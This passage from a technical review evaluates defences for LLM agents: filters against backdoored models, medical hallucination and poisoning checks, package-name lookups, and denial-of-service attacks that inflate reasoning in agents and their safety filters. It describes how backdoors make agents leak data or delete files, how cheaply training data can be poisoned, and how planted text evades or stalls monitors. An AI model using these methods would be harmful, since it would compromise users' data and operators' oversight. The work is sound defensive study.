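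Feng and colleagues also tried to detect these attacks with the kind of token probabilities that CleanGen uses. The attacker's words were only slightly more probable than others, and not consistently so. This was a preliminary study of the signal, not a full test of CleanGen. But CleanGen would probably have difficulty with these attacks, because if a poisoned memory entry misleads an unmodified model, a reference model that reads the same entry may well choose the same action.

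Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested filters on agents whose models contained backdoors. They trained small open models to handle customer service and browse the web on poisoned examples, which taught the models to leak the user's information when a trigger appeared. In some tests they poisoned the examples directly, and in others the poison came from compromised websites or tools that another agent had used while producing the examples.

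Two general-purpose filters, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, inspected what the agent read and did, and ended the task if they found anything suspicious. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Agent and source of the poison | No filter | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service, either source | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browsing, training examples | 100% | 94% | 95% |
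| Web browsing, compromised websites | 92% | 85% | 93% |

LlamaFirewall did somewhat better when a small agent trained on shop orders switched to airline bookings, cutting attack success from 55% to 37%. It made no difference with a larger model.

The filters checked for the wrong things. LlamaFirewall checked for prompt injection, insecure code and hidden characters, and Granite Guardian for jailbreaks and harmful or unethical behaviour. Sending a customer's address to a website can be a leak, or a legitimate step if a delivery company needs the address. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a filter has to consider the user's goal and the whole history of the task.

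A list of approved addresses might have stopped these leaks, but a backdoor can also make the agent misuse approved tools, for example by deleting records or changing someone's permissions.

Another method, Watch the Weights, compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find the main directions in which they changed. It then flags any task in which the model's internal activations align unusually strongly with those directions. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, it flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks.

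For customer service, the method learned what counts as usual mostly from general examples of tool use, so it classed ordinary airline bookings as unusual. An operator with good records of an agent's normal work might get far fewer false positives. Anthropic's jailbreak probe doesn't need a definition of usual behaviour because it learns from examples of harmful exchanges, but a defender has no such examples for an unknown backdoor.

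*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a related filter that measures how the activations change from each layer of the model to the next, and how far the overall pattern is from normal. Considering the layers together could reveal small deviations that would each look harmless alone, but this filter also needs a good sample of normal behaviour.

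### Checking whether the actions fit the request

ReAgent is a filter designed for backdoored agents. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, based it on the fact that a malicious action usually conflicts with either the agent's stated reasoning or the user's request. ReAgent makes two checks:

1. At each step, it asks whether the action matches the reasoning that the agent wrote just before it.
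2. At the end, it uses only the agent's reasoning to reconstruct what the user must have asked for, then compares this with the real request.

An attacker who avoids one check tends to fail the other. Suppose a user asks an agent to find errors in a file, and a trigger makes it delete the file. If the agent's reasoning mentions only the search, the first check should find the mismatch between the reasoning and the action. If the reasoning also mentions deleting the file, the reconstructed request will include a deletion the user never asked for.

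The triggers in these tests were ordinary parts of a request, such as the word "update" in a database task. ONION couldn't find them because, on average, it rated about 21 other words as more suspicious. Rewording didn't help much either, since a request to update a record has to mention updating it.

| Task | Attacks that ReAgent missed | Harmless tasks it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managing databases | 2–33% | 5–10% |
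| Managing files | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Online shopping | 10–48% | 12–24% |

The ranges cover three models and two types of backdoor. In the database tasks, the other three defences in the main comparison missed between 88% and 99% of attacks. ReAgent had more trouble with shopping because the backdoor made the agent buy Adidas whenever the user wanted sneakers, and buying Adidas is consistent with that request. Action filters have the same weakness against a hidden preference for a company.

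ReAgent uses the suspect model itself to make both checks. This saves the operator from running a second model, but it assumes that the backdoor hasn't damaged the model's ability to make them. An attacker who controls the training could also try to make the model approve its own malicious actions. The second check runs only when the task is over, by which time the agent may already have deleted the files.

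In one comparison, asking the model to explain its verdicts cut false positives from 38% to 6% and missed attacks from 14% to 10%. The explanations take more tokens, and a person has to read them to correct any remaining mistakes.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a similar method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, for models that answer questions. It has the model write out its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, because a backdoor often leads the model straight from the trigger to the attacker's answer. The report concludes that defences for language models still lag behind attacks. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, finds few defences made specifically for backdoored agents.

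### Scanning or retraining the model instead

An operator with access to the model's weights can look for a backdoor before using the model. One of the best results so far comes from a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. It gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples memorised during training, looks for recurring phrases in them, and tests whether any of these phrases affects the model as a trigger would. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

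Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. The test also covered only backdoors that always produce the same output. A trigger that varies or depends on context could escape the scanner, especially if the attacker trained the model not to react to near matches.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes CSO-LLM, a scanner that can accurately reconstruct a trigger phrase. The operator can then use a simple filter to check every input for that phrase, with almost no extra computation.

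Retraining the agent on clean data is less reliable. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time after retraining on thousands of clean examples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing tasks raised its success on normal work by about ten percentage points but left the backdoor intact. The agent could leak the data and still finish the task, so it lost no reward for leaking.

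In the CleanGen tests, fine-tuning eliminated the attack that favoured a brand and cut another's success rate from 77% to 12%, but a third's rose from 65% to 76%. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of these has happened. More specialised training may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method that disturbs the model's activations during training to bring out hidden behaviour, then trains against that behaviour. This improved the removal of backdoors when the trigger was unknown.

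The approaches differ in when they use computing power and in whether they could stop an attack that someone plants in an agent's memory once the model is in use.

| Approach | Access needed | When it uses extra computing | Could it stop an attack planted later in memory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking or rewording inputs | Inputs, and answers if rewording | For every text | Yes, if it also checks memory entries |
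| Comparing token probabilities | Both models' probabilities | For every token | Doubtful |
| Comparing actions with the request | The agent's reasoning and actions | At every step | Yes, if the action conflicts with the request |
| Scanning the model | The model's internals | Once per model | No |
| Retraining the model | The weights and clean data | Once per model | No |

When thousands of people will use a downloaded model, scanning it for backdoors first is worth the small effort. The agent's actions still need to be checked, because a model without a backdoor can act on poisoned entries in the agent's memory. Customers who rent a model through an online service usually can't scan or retrain it themselves, so they depend on the provider to do that and on their own filters to catch other attacks.

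## Hallucination: checking answers against medical knowledge

A model can give a false answer even if nobody has poisoned it or planted a trigger. Filters against jailbreaks and prompt injection look for signs of what an attacker wants, and a hallucination may show none. A hallucination filter has to judge whether the answer is true, so it needs either a source of facts or a measure of the model's confidence.

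Medicine is a good test of such filters because errors are common and can hurt people. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency-department visits. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, and 42% contained hallucinations. The model sometimes invented a symptom, such as a headache, or a follow-up appointment.

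The cause of an error affects which filter can catch it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) calls answers that are both wrong and arbitrary "confabulations". For example, a model might correctly name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one attempt and get it wrong on the next. But a model that learned a common misconception from its training data will make the same mistake every time. An attacker can cause consistent mistakes like this by poisoning the data, and the best-known medical filter comes from a study of such an attack.

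### A medical model trained on false articles

Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University published the study in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They used a language model to write false medical articles and added them to the Pile, a popular collection of training text that includes medical research from the database PubMed. In one experiment they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that this took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

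Models trained on the altered data produced 4.8% more harmful content. That is a modest increase, although Tangermann writes that a poisoned model "falls apart". It is more worrying that ordinary tests didn't detect the poisoning. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* explains that benchmarks such as MedQA and PubMedQA test whether a model can recall and reason about medical knowledge, and don't specifically look for misinformation. A model can therefore pass a medical exam and still give false answers about vaccines if the exam hardly mentions them.

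The team also tried to repair the models after training, but neither better prompts nor further training on how to follow instructions undid the damage. Screening the training data would have been difficult too, because about 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources. The researchers therefore built an output filter that checks the model's claims, regardless of why a claim might be false.

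### Checking each claim against a graph

The filter compares the model's answer with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between pairs of terms. For example, a graph might link "ibuprofen" to "fever" with the relation "treats". The filter works in three steps:

1. It finds the medical terms in the answer and extracts the claims that connect them.
2. It matches those terms and relations to the graph.
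3. It flags any claim that it can't find there as possible misinformation.

Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 passages in which the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. Artsi and colleagues give an F1 score of 85.7% and a precision of 81.3%, meaning that roughly one flag in five was wrong. However, the F1 score and the 91.9% detection rate imply a slightly lower precision of about 80%.

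The share of flags that are wrong would probably be much higher in real use, where harmful passages are rarer. If half of the test passages were harmful, the filter wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 passages in a hospital's system were harmful, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. That is too many errors for a filter that blocks answers, though it might be acceptable for one that marks sentences for a doctor to check.

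The chance of a false positive also grows with the number of claims in a passage, as it does with the number of steps in an agent's task. If the graph lacked 3% of true claims and the filter flagged any passage containing a claim missing from the graph, it would flag about 22% of correct passages with eight claims.

NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, reports that the filter runs in nearly real time on consumer-grade hardware. It works with any model because it checks only the answer. Eric Oermann, who led the research, thinks it could help against ordinary hallucinations as well as poisoning. That seems likely for false claims about treatments, but the 91.9% was measured on the output of deliberately poisoned models. Ordinary hallucinations may be harder to catch, for example if the model names the right drug but gets the dose slightly wrong.

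### Scoring the evidence for a claim

Simple matching against a knowledge graph can't confirm a true claim that the graph supports only indirectly. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduce FAITH, which scores each claim by the path that connects its terms in the graph.

FAITH first has GPT-4o extract the claims, using five examples written by clinicians, and then has it reread them critically to remove any it made up. It converts each term to a standard code, so that "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) count as the same thing. It then finds the shortest path between the two terms. If the path passes through one other term, the score is

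*W* = *S* / (exp(100 · *PR*) / *u*₁ + 1 / *u*₂)

*S* measures how close the relations on the path are in meaning to the relation in the claim. *PR* is the PageRank of the middle term, which measures how central it is in the graph. *u*₁ and *u*₂ reflect how often the relations on the path's two links occur together with the claimed relation. If the graph links the terms directly, the score is *S* times *u*.

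If *S* is 0.9 and every *u* is 1 for the claim that a dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis, a lung disease, a direct link would give a score of 0.9. A path through a very specific term, with a *PR* close to zero, would give 0.9 / 2 = 0.45. A path through a general term such as "disease", with a *PR* of 0.01, would give 0.9 / 3.72, or about 0.24. The lower score makes sense because almost any two medical terms are connected through "disease".

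Scores range from −1 to 1, and a negative score suggests that the claim contradicts the graph. Path length alone couldn't show a contradiction, because a drug that treats a condition and a drug that makes it worse may both be one link away from it. FAITH relies on *S* to tell the two apart, which may be a weakness because the usual numerical measures of meaning often rate opposites as similar.

Zhou and colleagues compared FAITH's scores with 20 UK clinicians' ratings of answers to 16 questions. The correlation was 0.70, against 0.08 for BLEU-4, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference answer. FAITH was less good at finding the exact error. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer, and FAITH identified 59% of these claims. In 84% of the flawed answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring ones, so the scores would help a reviewer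 decide what to check first.

Zhou and colleagues also used FAITH to filter GPT-4o's answers to MedQA questions. One version withheld the lowest-scoring 5% to 50% of answers. Another looked up relevant facts in the graph for low-scoring answers and had the model answer again. Both improved accuracy, and selecting answers by FAITH score worked better than selecting those the model was least certain about. Looking up facts only for low-scoring answers also uses fewer resources than doing so for every question.

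### What medical knowledge costs

FAITH uses the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and contains 3.4 million concepts and 23 million relationships. No company would build such a resource for a single filter, but medicine is unusual in already having one. A firm that wanted to check claims about building regulations, for example, might have to create its own.

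The scores also depend on the quality of the graph. They became less reliable when Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the concepts at random or added 20% more links that were false. Smaller medical graphs ranked the models in the same order as UMLS did, but performance varied between graphs.

Someone must also keep the graph up to date. US regulators approved sotorasib in 2021, so a graph from 2020 might have no link between the drug and lung cancer. A filter using that graph would then flag correct advice about the drug, and doctors are most likely to ask about new treatments. When guidelines change, an old graph would also support outdated advice. Software that adds facts automatically from new papers could update the graph faster, but it could also add false ones.

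The two filters treat missing knowledge in opposite ways. Alber's filter flags any claim it can't match. FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" if one of its terms isn't in the graph, and leaves it out of the score. This avoids penalising new but true claims, but an invented drug wouldn't lower an answer's score either. In a hospital, it would probably be best to show the doctor the "unverifiable" label, since a drug name missing from 200 vocabularies is worth checking.

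Abbreviations can cause errors before the filter checks a claim against the graph. Artsi and colleagues give the example of "OD", which means "once daily" in Britain but "right eye" in North America. HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, also has different units and thresholds in different countries. A filter that gets these wrong could approve a false claim or flag a true one, so each country may need its own rules.

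A general medical graph contains facts about headaches but can't show whether a particular patient had one, so it wouldn't catch the invented symptoms in GPT-4's discharge summaries. To catch those, the filter would have to compare each summary with the patient's record.

Checking claims also doesn't reveal what the model left out. In the same experiment, 47% of the GPT-4 summaries omitted something clinically relevant. In another, specialised drug-safety programs found 280 relevant interactions in real patients' medication lists, while GPT-4 found 80. A filter could confirm that all 80 were real without detecting the other 200. A hospital that already has a drug-safety program should use it to check prescriptions directly, rather than use a filter to check the model's output about them.

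### Asking the model several times

Semantic entropy needs no store of facts because it measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when the filter submits the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues developed it to detect confabulations, reasoning that a model's answers will vary if it is guessing.

Two answers can use different words and still agree, so the filter first groups them by meaning. A small language model checks each pair, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls into group *k*, then

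*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose the filter samples ten answers to the question "What does sotorasib target?" If all ten agree, *H* is 0. If six give the right protein variant and four give another, *H* is about 0.67. If all ten differ, *H* is ln 10, or about 2.3. The filter flags the answer if *H* exceeds a threshold.

The right threshold depends on how the score is scaled. *HalluScan* (2026), which compares ways of detecting hallucinations, divides *H* by its largest possible value so that the score runs from 0 to 1. With ten answers, an even split between two meanings scores only 0.30, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss a model that named one drug in five answers and a different drug in the other five.

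In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy detected errors better than the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens. It requires no retraining and almost no medical knowledge. However, it needs more computation because it always requires several answers, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, plus up to 45 comparisons between pairs. The model can write the answers in parallel, so the user does not have to wait ten times as long.

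For long answers, the filter has to check each claim separately, because two essays will rarely agree on everything. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that compares each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt. Each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the claim's score is the entropy over these three groups. The entropy is zero if all 25 answers support the claim, and also if all 25 contradict it. Unanimous contradiction is likely to be rare for a claim the model has just made, but the filter should still check which group is the largest.

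A more serious limitation is that the score depends only on the model's own answers. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic". If poisoned articles had trained a model to say that a vaccine is dangerous, it might repeat this in all ten answers and get a perfect score. Alber's filter could catch the claim because it checks the answer against medical knowledge from outside the model.

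The same limitation applies when a model checks its own work. In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, checks each fact separately and then revises the draft. Artsi and colleagues report that, on questions that ask for a list, this raised the share of correct items from 17% to 36% and cut the average number of false ones from 2.95 to 0.68. This is a large improvement for a method that needs no outside data, but almost two-thirds of the remaining items were wrong.

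### Dropping the least certain claims

With the filters described so far, the user can't know how often the answers that pass will be wrong. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a filter that lets the user choose an error rate in advance. The filter splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works with any model.

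Conformal prediction needs a set of sample answers in which people have marked every claim as true or false. For each sample answer, the operator notes the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or zero if every claim is true. A cut-off at that number would have removed everything false from the answer. The operator then sorts these numbers from lowest to highest. With *n* sample answers and an accepted error rate of α, the cut-off is the number in position

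*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 answers and an error rate of 20%, *k* is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, which rounds up to 41. The filter then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the 41st number.

The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the 50 samples. The score of the new answer's highest-scoring false claim is then equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places among the sample scores. In 41 of those places, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the filter deletes every false claim. The chance that no false claim survives is therefore at least 41/51, or just over 80%.

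Here is an invented answer about ibuprofen, with a cut-off of 0.75.

| Claim | Score | True? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It relieves pain | 0.97 | Yes | Kept |
| It lowers fever | 0.94 | Yes | Kept |
| It can irritate the stomach | 0.86 | Yes | Kept |
| It can cause bleeding in people who take blood thinners | 0.71 | Yes | Deleted |
| It is safe throughout pregnancy | 0.62 | No | Deleted |

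The filter removes a dangerous false claim but also a true warning. If the operator accepted an error rate of 40%, the cut-off would be the 31st number instead of the 41st. If that number were 0.60, all five claims would pass the filter, including the false one.

The shortened answer counts as correct because everything left in it is true, but a patient on blood thinners could be harmed by relying on it. An empty answer would also count as correct. In medicine, it would be safer to label doubtful claims than to delete them, or at least to exempt warnings from deletion.

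Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with three kinds of question. The scoring method that worked best had the model write five more answers and counted how many contained each claim, a similar idea to semantic entropy.

| Task | Gain in the share of answers with no false claims | Claims deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short biographies | from about 25% to about 80% | about half |
| Questions typed into Google | about 15 percentage points | about a quarter |
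| Mathematics problems | about 15 percentage points | about a tenth |

GPT-4 started at around 75% on the last two tasks. It did much worse on biographies, partly because they contain more claims. If each claim is true 90% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims 12% of the time.

Some of the shortened biographies were still useful. A Canadian journalist's biography lost his date of birth and award nominations but kept the newspaper he worked for and the subjects he covered. Others lost more. When the model listed four people called John Estes, the filter kept only a blues guitarist, so a user looking for a different John Estes would have learned nothing.

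The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the sample ones. If a hospital sets its cut-off using questions about common painkillers and doctors then ask about rare cancers, the 80% guarantee no longer holds. An attacker can also choose questions on which the model is confidently wrong. The operator has to set the cut-off again whenever the model changes, because a new model's scores may mean something different.

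The 80% is also an average, so the guarantee would still hold if the answers were always right for common diseases and mostly wrong for rare ones. It also averages over sets of sample answers, so an operator with an unlucky set will get a lower figure. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, using one half to set the cut-off and the other to test it, the share of correct answers typically varied by about nine percentage points. With only 25 answers in each half, much of this variation was probably chance.

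This filter needs some domain knowledge, though far less than a graph does. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the answers themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels by paid online workers. Labelling 50 medical answers would take a doctor perhaps a few days, which is far less work than maintaining a database of 3.4 million concepts.

Deleting claims one at a time causes problems when they depend on each other. If the filter removes the second step of a calculation, the third may still be true but no longer follow from the steps that remain. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining steps make sense together as well as being true. These dependencies also matter in an agent's plans, where removing one step can make the next one harmful.

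### When a lookup is enough

Some claims are much easier to check than medical ones. Programming agents often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software from a public registry, and attackers can register malware under package names that models invent. A filter can check whether a package exists by looking it up in the registry, without analysing what the package does.

Invented packages are still common. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were invented, and 21.7% of those named by open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with open weights, had a rate of 4.8%, which was higher than the rates for the two Claude models but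 within the commercial range. The wide gap between open and commercial models in 2024 had therefore closed among leading models, but the best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024.

Small models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages and found that every model invented some packages. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the packages it named. A version with 6.7 billion parameters invented 13% of its Python packages, compared with 36% for the smaller model, but it still invented 45% of its packages in Rust, a less common language.

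In Churilov's study, models invented packages in 2.2% to 3.4% of responses, so an agent that writes 100 pieces of code will probably invent at least one. Looking up each package is therefore worthwhile even with a good model, and it takes almost no resources. Churilov's checks made 14,821 requests to public databases with no server errors.

Even this lookup requires some domain knowledge. Churilov first used saved lists of packages, then switched to the live registries and corrected other mistakes, which lowered the estimated rates by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 296 of 1,394 supposed hallucinations turned out to be errors or uncertain cases. Only 51 of these were real packages missing from the old lists. Another 189 were correct code using packages that are installed under one name and imported under another. For example, programmers install PyYAML but import it as "yaml". A filter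 that didn't account for this would block working programs.

A table of about 1,157 such names corrects most of these mistakes. A company with private packages would also have to add its own registry, or the filter would treat those packages as invented. This requires much less upkeep than a medical graph, and the registries keep the list of existing packages up to date.

The lookup can also happen while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors the model's output as it is generated and aims to prevent invented packages altogether. It also counts a real package as a hallucination if it belongs to a different programming language, so a filter has to check the name against the right language's registry.

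However, a package that exists may not be safe. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 became real packages within about six months, and at least one contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. If an attacker has registered an invented name, a filter that checks only whether the package exists will approve it. The filter should also check the package's age and whether it appears in a database of known malware. For sensitive work, a list of approved packages would be safer still.

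Most of an agent's claims are harder to look up than a package name. When the agent in the Lisbon booking says that a hotel offers free cancellation, a filter can open the hotel's terms, but it must then work out whether they apply to a group of twelve, on those dates and at the rate the agent chose. The filter may misread the terms just as the agent did. The page could also contain a prompt injection. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, which gives guidance to hospitals, warns that instructions hidden in web pages or clinical notes are often a more pressing danger to agents than poisoned training data. A filter that reads outside documents can follow the same hidden instructions, so it should have no tools of its own and should return only a verdict.

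## Denial of service: when the filter is the target

Filters slow agents down. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different filter models. Over 200 turns, the fastest would delay an agent by less than a second and the slowest by nearly five minutes.

Denial-of-service attacks on agents take three forms. An attacker can send inputs that make the model do far more work than the task needs. An attacker who can tamper with training can plant behaviour that makes the model useless when a trigger appears. Attackers can also target the filter, so that it blocks legitimate requests or takes so long that the agent stalls.

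### Costly work that looks harmless

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) attacked models that reason at length before answering by adding unrelated, laborious problems to the text a model reads alongside the user's question. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o1 used about 7,440 reasoning tokens per question instead of 160, and still answered every question correctly. Providers usually hide the reasoning, and many users pay a flat fee, so such a user would notice only a delay while the company running the service paid for the extra tokens.

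Newer models don't seem to resist this better. In tests added in 2026, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of that increase may be because newer models reason more in general.

Agents are more exposed than chatbots because each tool call can lead to another long response. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious tools that drew agents into long exchanges before returning the correct result. In the most extreme case, the average output per request rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The agents still completed most of their tasks, but other work on the same machines ran at about half its normal speed.

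Content filters mostly missed this attack because the text contained nothing forbidden. Two safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, checked the full record of each task and flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. A perplexity filter, which flags unpredictable text, did no better. Its threshold was the highest perplexity found in ordinary tool descriptions, between 39 and 94 depending on the model used to measure it. The attack text scored between 11 and 15, so it passed.

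The same judges did flag many attacks modelled on OverThink. Kumar and colleagues had found that three other filters, including an older Llama Guard, flagged none. The later study put the extra problem in the user's request instead of a retrieved document, which may have made it more conspicuous.

Kumar and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o remove irrelevant text from each document, or reword the document, before the model read it. The table compares attack text written to fit any document with attack text tailored to a specific document.

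| Defence | Attack text | Reasoning, relative to no attack | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | none | 1× | 60% |
| Remove irrelevant text | Fits any document | about 6× | 0% |
| Remove irrelevant text | Tailored | 0.8× | 30% |
| Reword the document | Fits any document | 0.5× | 50% |
| Reword the document | Tailored | 1.5× | 40% |

Rewording seems better than removing text, though the accuracy figures are questionable. The undefended model reportedly scored 100% under attack but only 60% without one, and the paper's text gives 40% where its table gives 30%. Against the general attack, removing text did more harm than good, because the extra reasoning remained and all the answers were wrong.

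A more promising idea, which they didn't test, is to use only the user's question to decide how much reasoning to allow. A request to book a hotel in Lisbon is simple, so it would get a small allowance, and nothing on a hotel's page could raise it. The drawback is that some simple requests depend on difficult documents. "Does this contract let us cancel?" is short but may need a lot of reasoning.

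### What limits achieve

Operators can limit the tokens, time, money or tool calls a task uses. A limit on each response isn't enough for an agent. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, no response could exceed 16,384 tokens, but six tool calls could still use nearly 100,000.

A limit on the whole task works better. In that study, Llama 3.3 normally used 260 tokens per request but 81,830 under attack, about 315 times as many. A limit of 2,600 tokens would have held the increase to tenfold. It would also have stopped any legitimate task that needed 3,000 tokens, so the operator has to know how many tokens its agents normally use.

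Limits cap the damage but don't detect the attack. When the researchers tightened them, the attack still worked on most models and used as much of the allowance as it could. If a spending limit applies to a customer's account, an attacker who exhausts it also locks the customer out. The researchers recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with what is normal for the tool. A currency converter that suddenly needs six calls and thousands of tokens should look suspicious even if every word is harmless.

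Cutting off a model's reasoning at a fixed point can also discard useful work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, tried to distinguish productive from runaway reasoning by monitoring the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next. Their classifier takes two inputs, the split of attention between the request and the model's own output, and the similarity between the attention patterns in the two. It runs each time the text doubles in length, so even a very long answer needs only a few checks.

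The classifier sorted reasoning into four states, from answering directly to looping endlessly, with an average F1 score of 89.8%. It could often detect trouble before the output visibly repeated. Adjusting the model's attention at that point cut the share of answers that got stuck in a loop by 9.8 percentage points on average. This reduction is useful, but it doesn't replace a hard limit, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

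### Uselessness on cue

The backdoor that made models write gibberish after a trigger phrase was a denial-of-service attack. Attackers can plant other disruptive behaviour the same way. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two attacks, BadReasoner and BadThink, whose triggers make models reason excessively.

Backdoors can also trigger refusals. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 20 examples to refuse safe requests containing a certain sentence. GPT-3.5 then refused 77.8% of such requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The trigger was an ordinary sentence, so a filter like ONION, which looks for words that don't fit, would probably miss it.

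These backdoors should be easier to notice than ones that quietly leak data, because a sudden rise in refusals or token use shows up in ordinary monitoring. The operator can then switch to another model while investigating.

### A filter that reasons for twelve minutes

Many newer agents use a reasoning model as their action filter because it can take the whole situation into account. The filter often receives the same outside text as the agent. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target* that an attacker can plant text there that makes the filter reason at great length, without needing access to the agent or the filter. The attack succeeds even if the filter eventually reaches the right verdict, because the agent has to wait for that verdict before acting.

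They developed the text on a small open filter and tested it on eight models acting as filters, including that one. The filters' reasoning became 13 to 63 times as long as it was for harmless text of the same length. Six earlier attacks, designed for other uses of language models, lengthened the reasoning of one of these filters by at most 20%.

The researchers then tried the attack on four kinds of working agent. The table shows how long the filter took.

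| Agent | Normally | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web browsing | 1.3 seconds per action | 35 seconds per action |
| Programming | about 138 seconds per task | over 59 minutes per task |
| Several agents working together | about 5 seconds per check | 731 seconds for the slowest check |
| Controlling a desktop computer | 12 seconds per action | 179 seconds per action |

The programming figure appears to be an estimate that assumes time grows in proportion to tokens. The 731-second figure, a 148-fold slowdown, was the worst case; the average slowdown when the text arrived through a tool was about tenfold. The effect also varied by subject, with filters using about 12 times as many tokens on healthcare tasks but only 1.3 times as many on legal ones.

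The desktop result shouldn't count as a success for the attack, because the slowdown appeared only when the researchers forced the filter to keep writing past its normal stopping point, which the study assumes an outside attacker can't do. That agent's filter had been trained to give short verdicts, and the planted text alone didn't make it write longer ones. This is good evidence for filters that give short answers.

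A slow filter can also hold up agents that never read the planted text. In one test, a supervising agent gave work to four others, which took turns using one filter. One worker read a poisoned document, and its checks occupied the filter for more than 12 minutes. The other workers' throughput fell by 23.3%, and they waited between 113 and 146 seconds for their own checks. If a company runs hundreds of agents through one filter, a single web page could therefore slow down many of them.

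A standard classifier for prompt injection failed to detect the text, scoring it below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, while familiar injections scored 1.0. A threshold low enough to catch it would probably also flag a great deal of ordinary text.

Zhou and colleagues' results don't clearly support their suggestion that more capable filters are more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully. In the web-browsing tests, the attack slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, by a factor of only 6.9. A small Qwen model slowed by a factor of 2.8, so capability alone doesn't explain the differences.

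The filter's input probably matters more. The researchers compare the programming agent they tested with Claude Code's auto mode, but Claude Code's action filter doesn't receive tool results. Text on a web page can reach the filter only if the agent copies that text into a command, which should make this kind of slowdown much harder to cause.

### When the filter runs out of time

An operator who sets a time limit on the filter must also decide whether to allow or block an action that the filter hasn't finished checking. Zhou and colleagues tested both options on ten tasks in an online shop, with a limit of 30 seconds per check.

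| Condition | Tasks completed | Average time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds |
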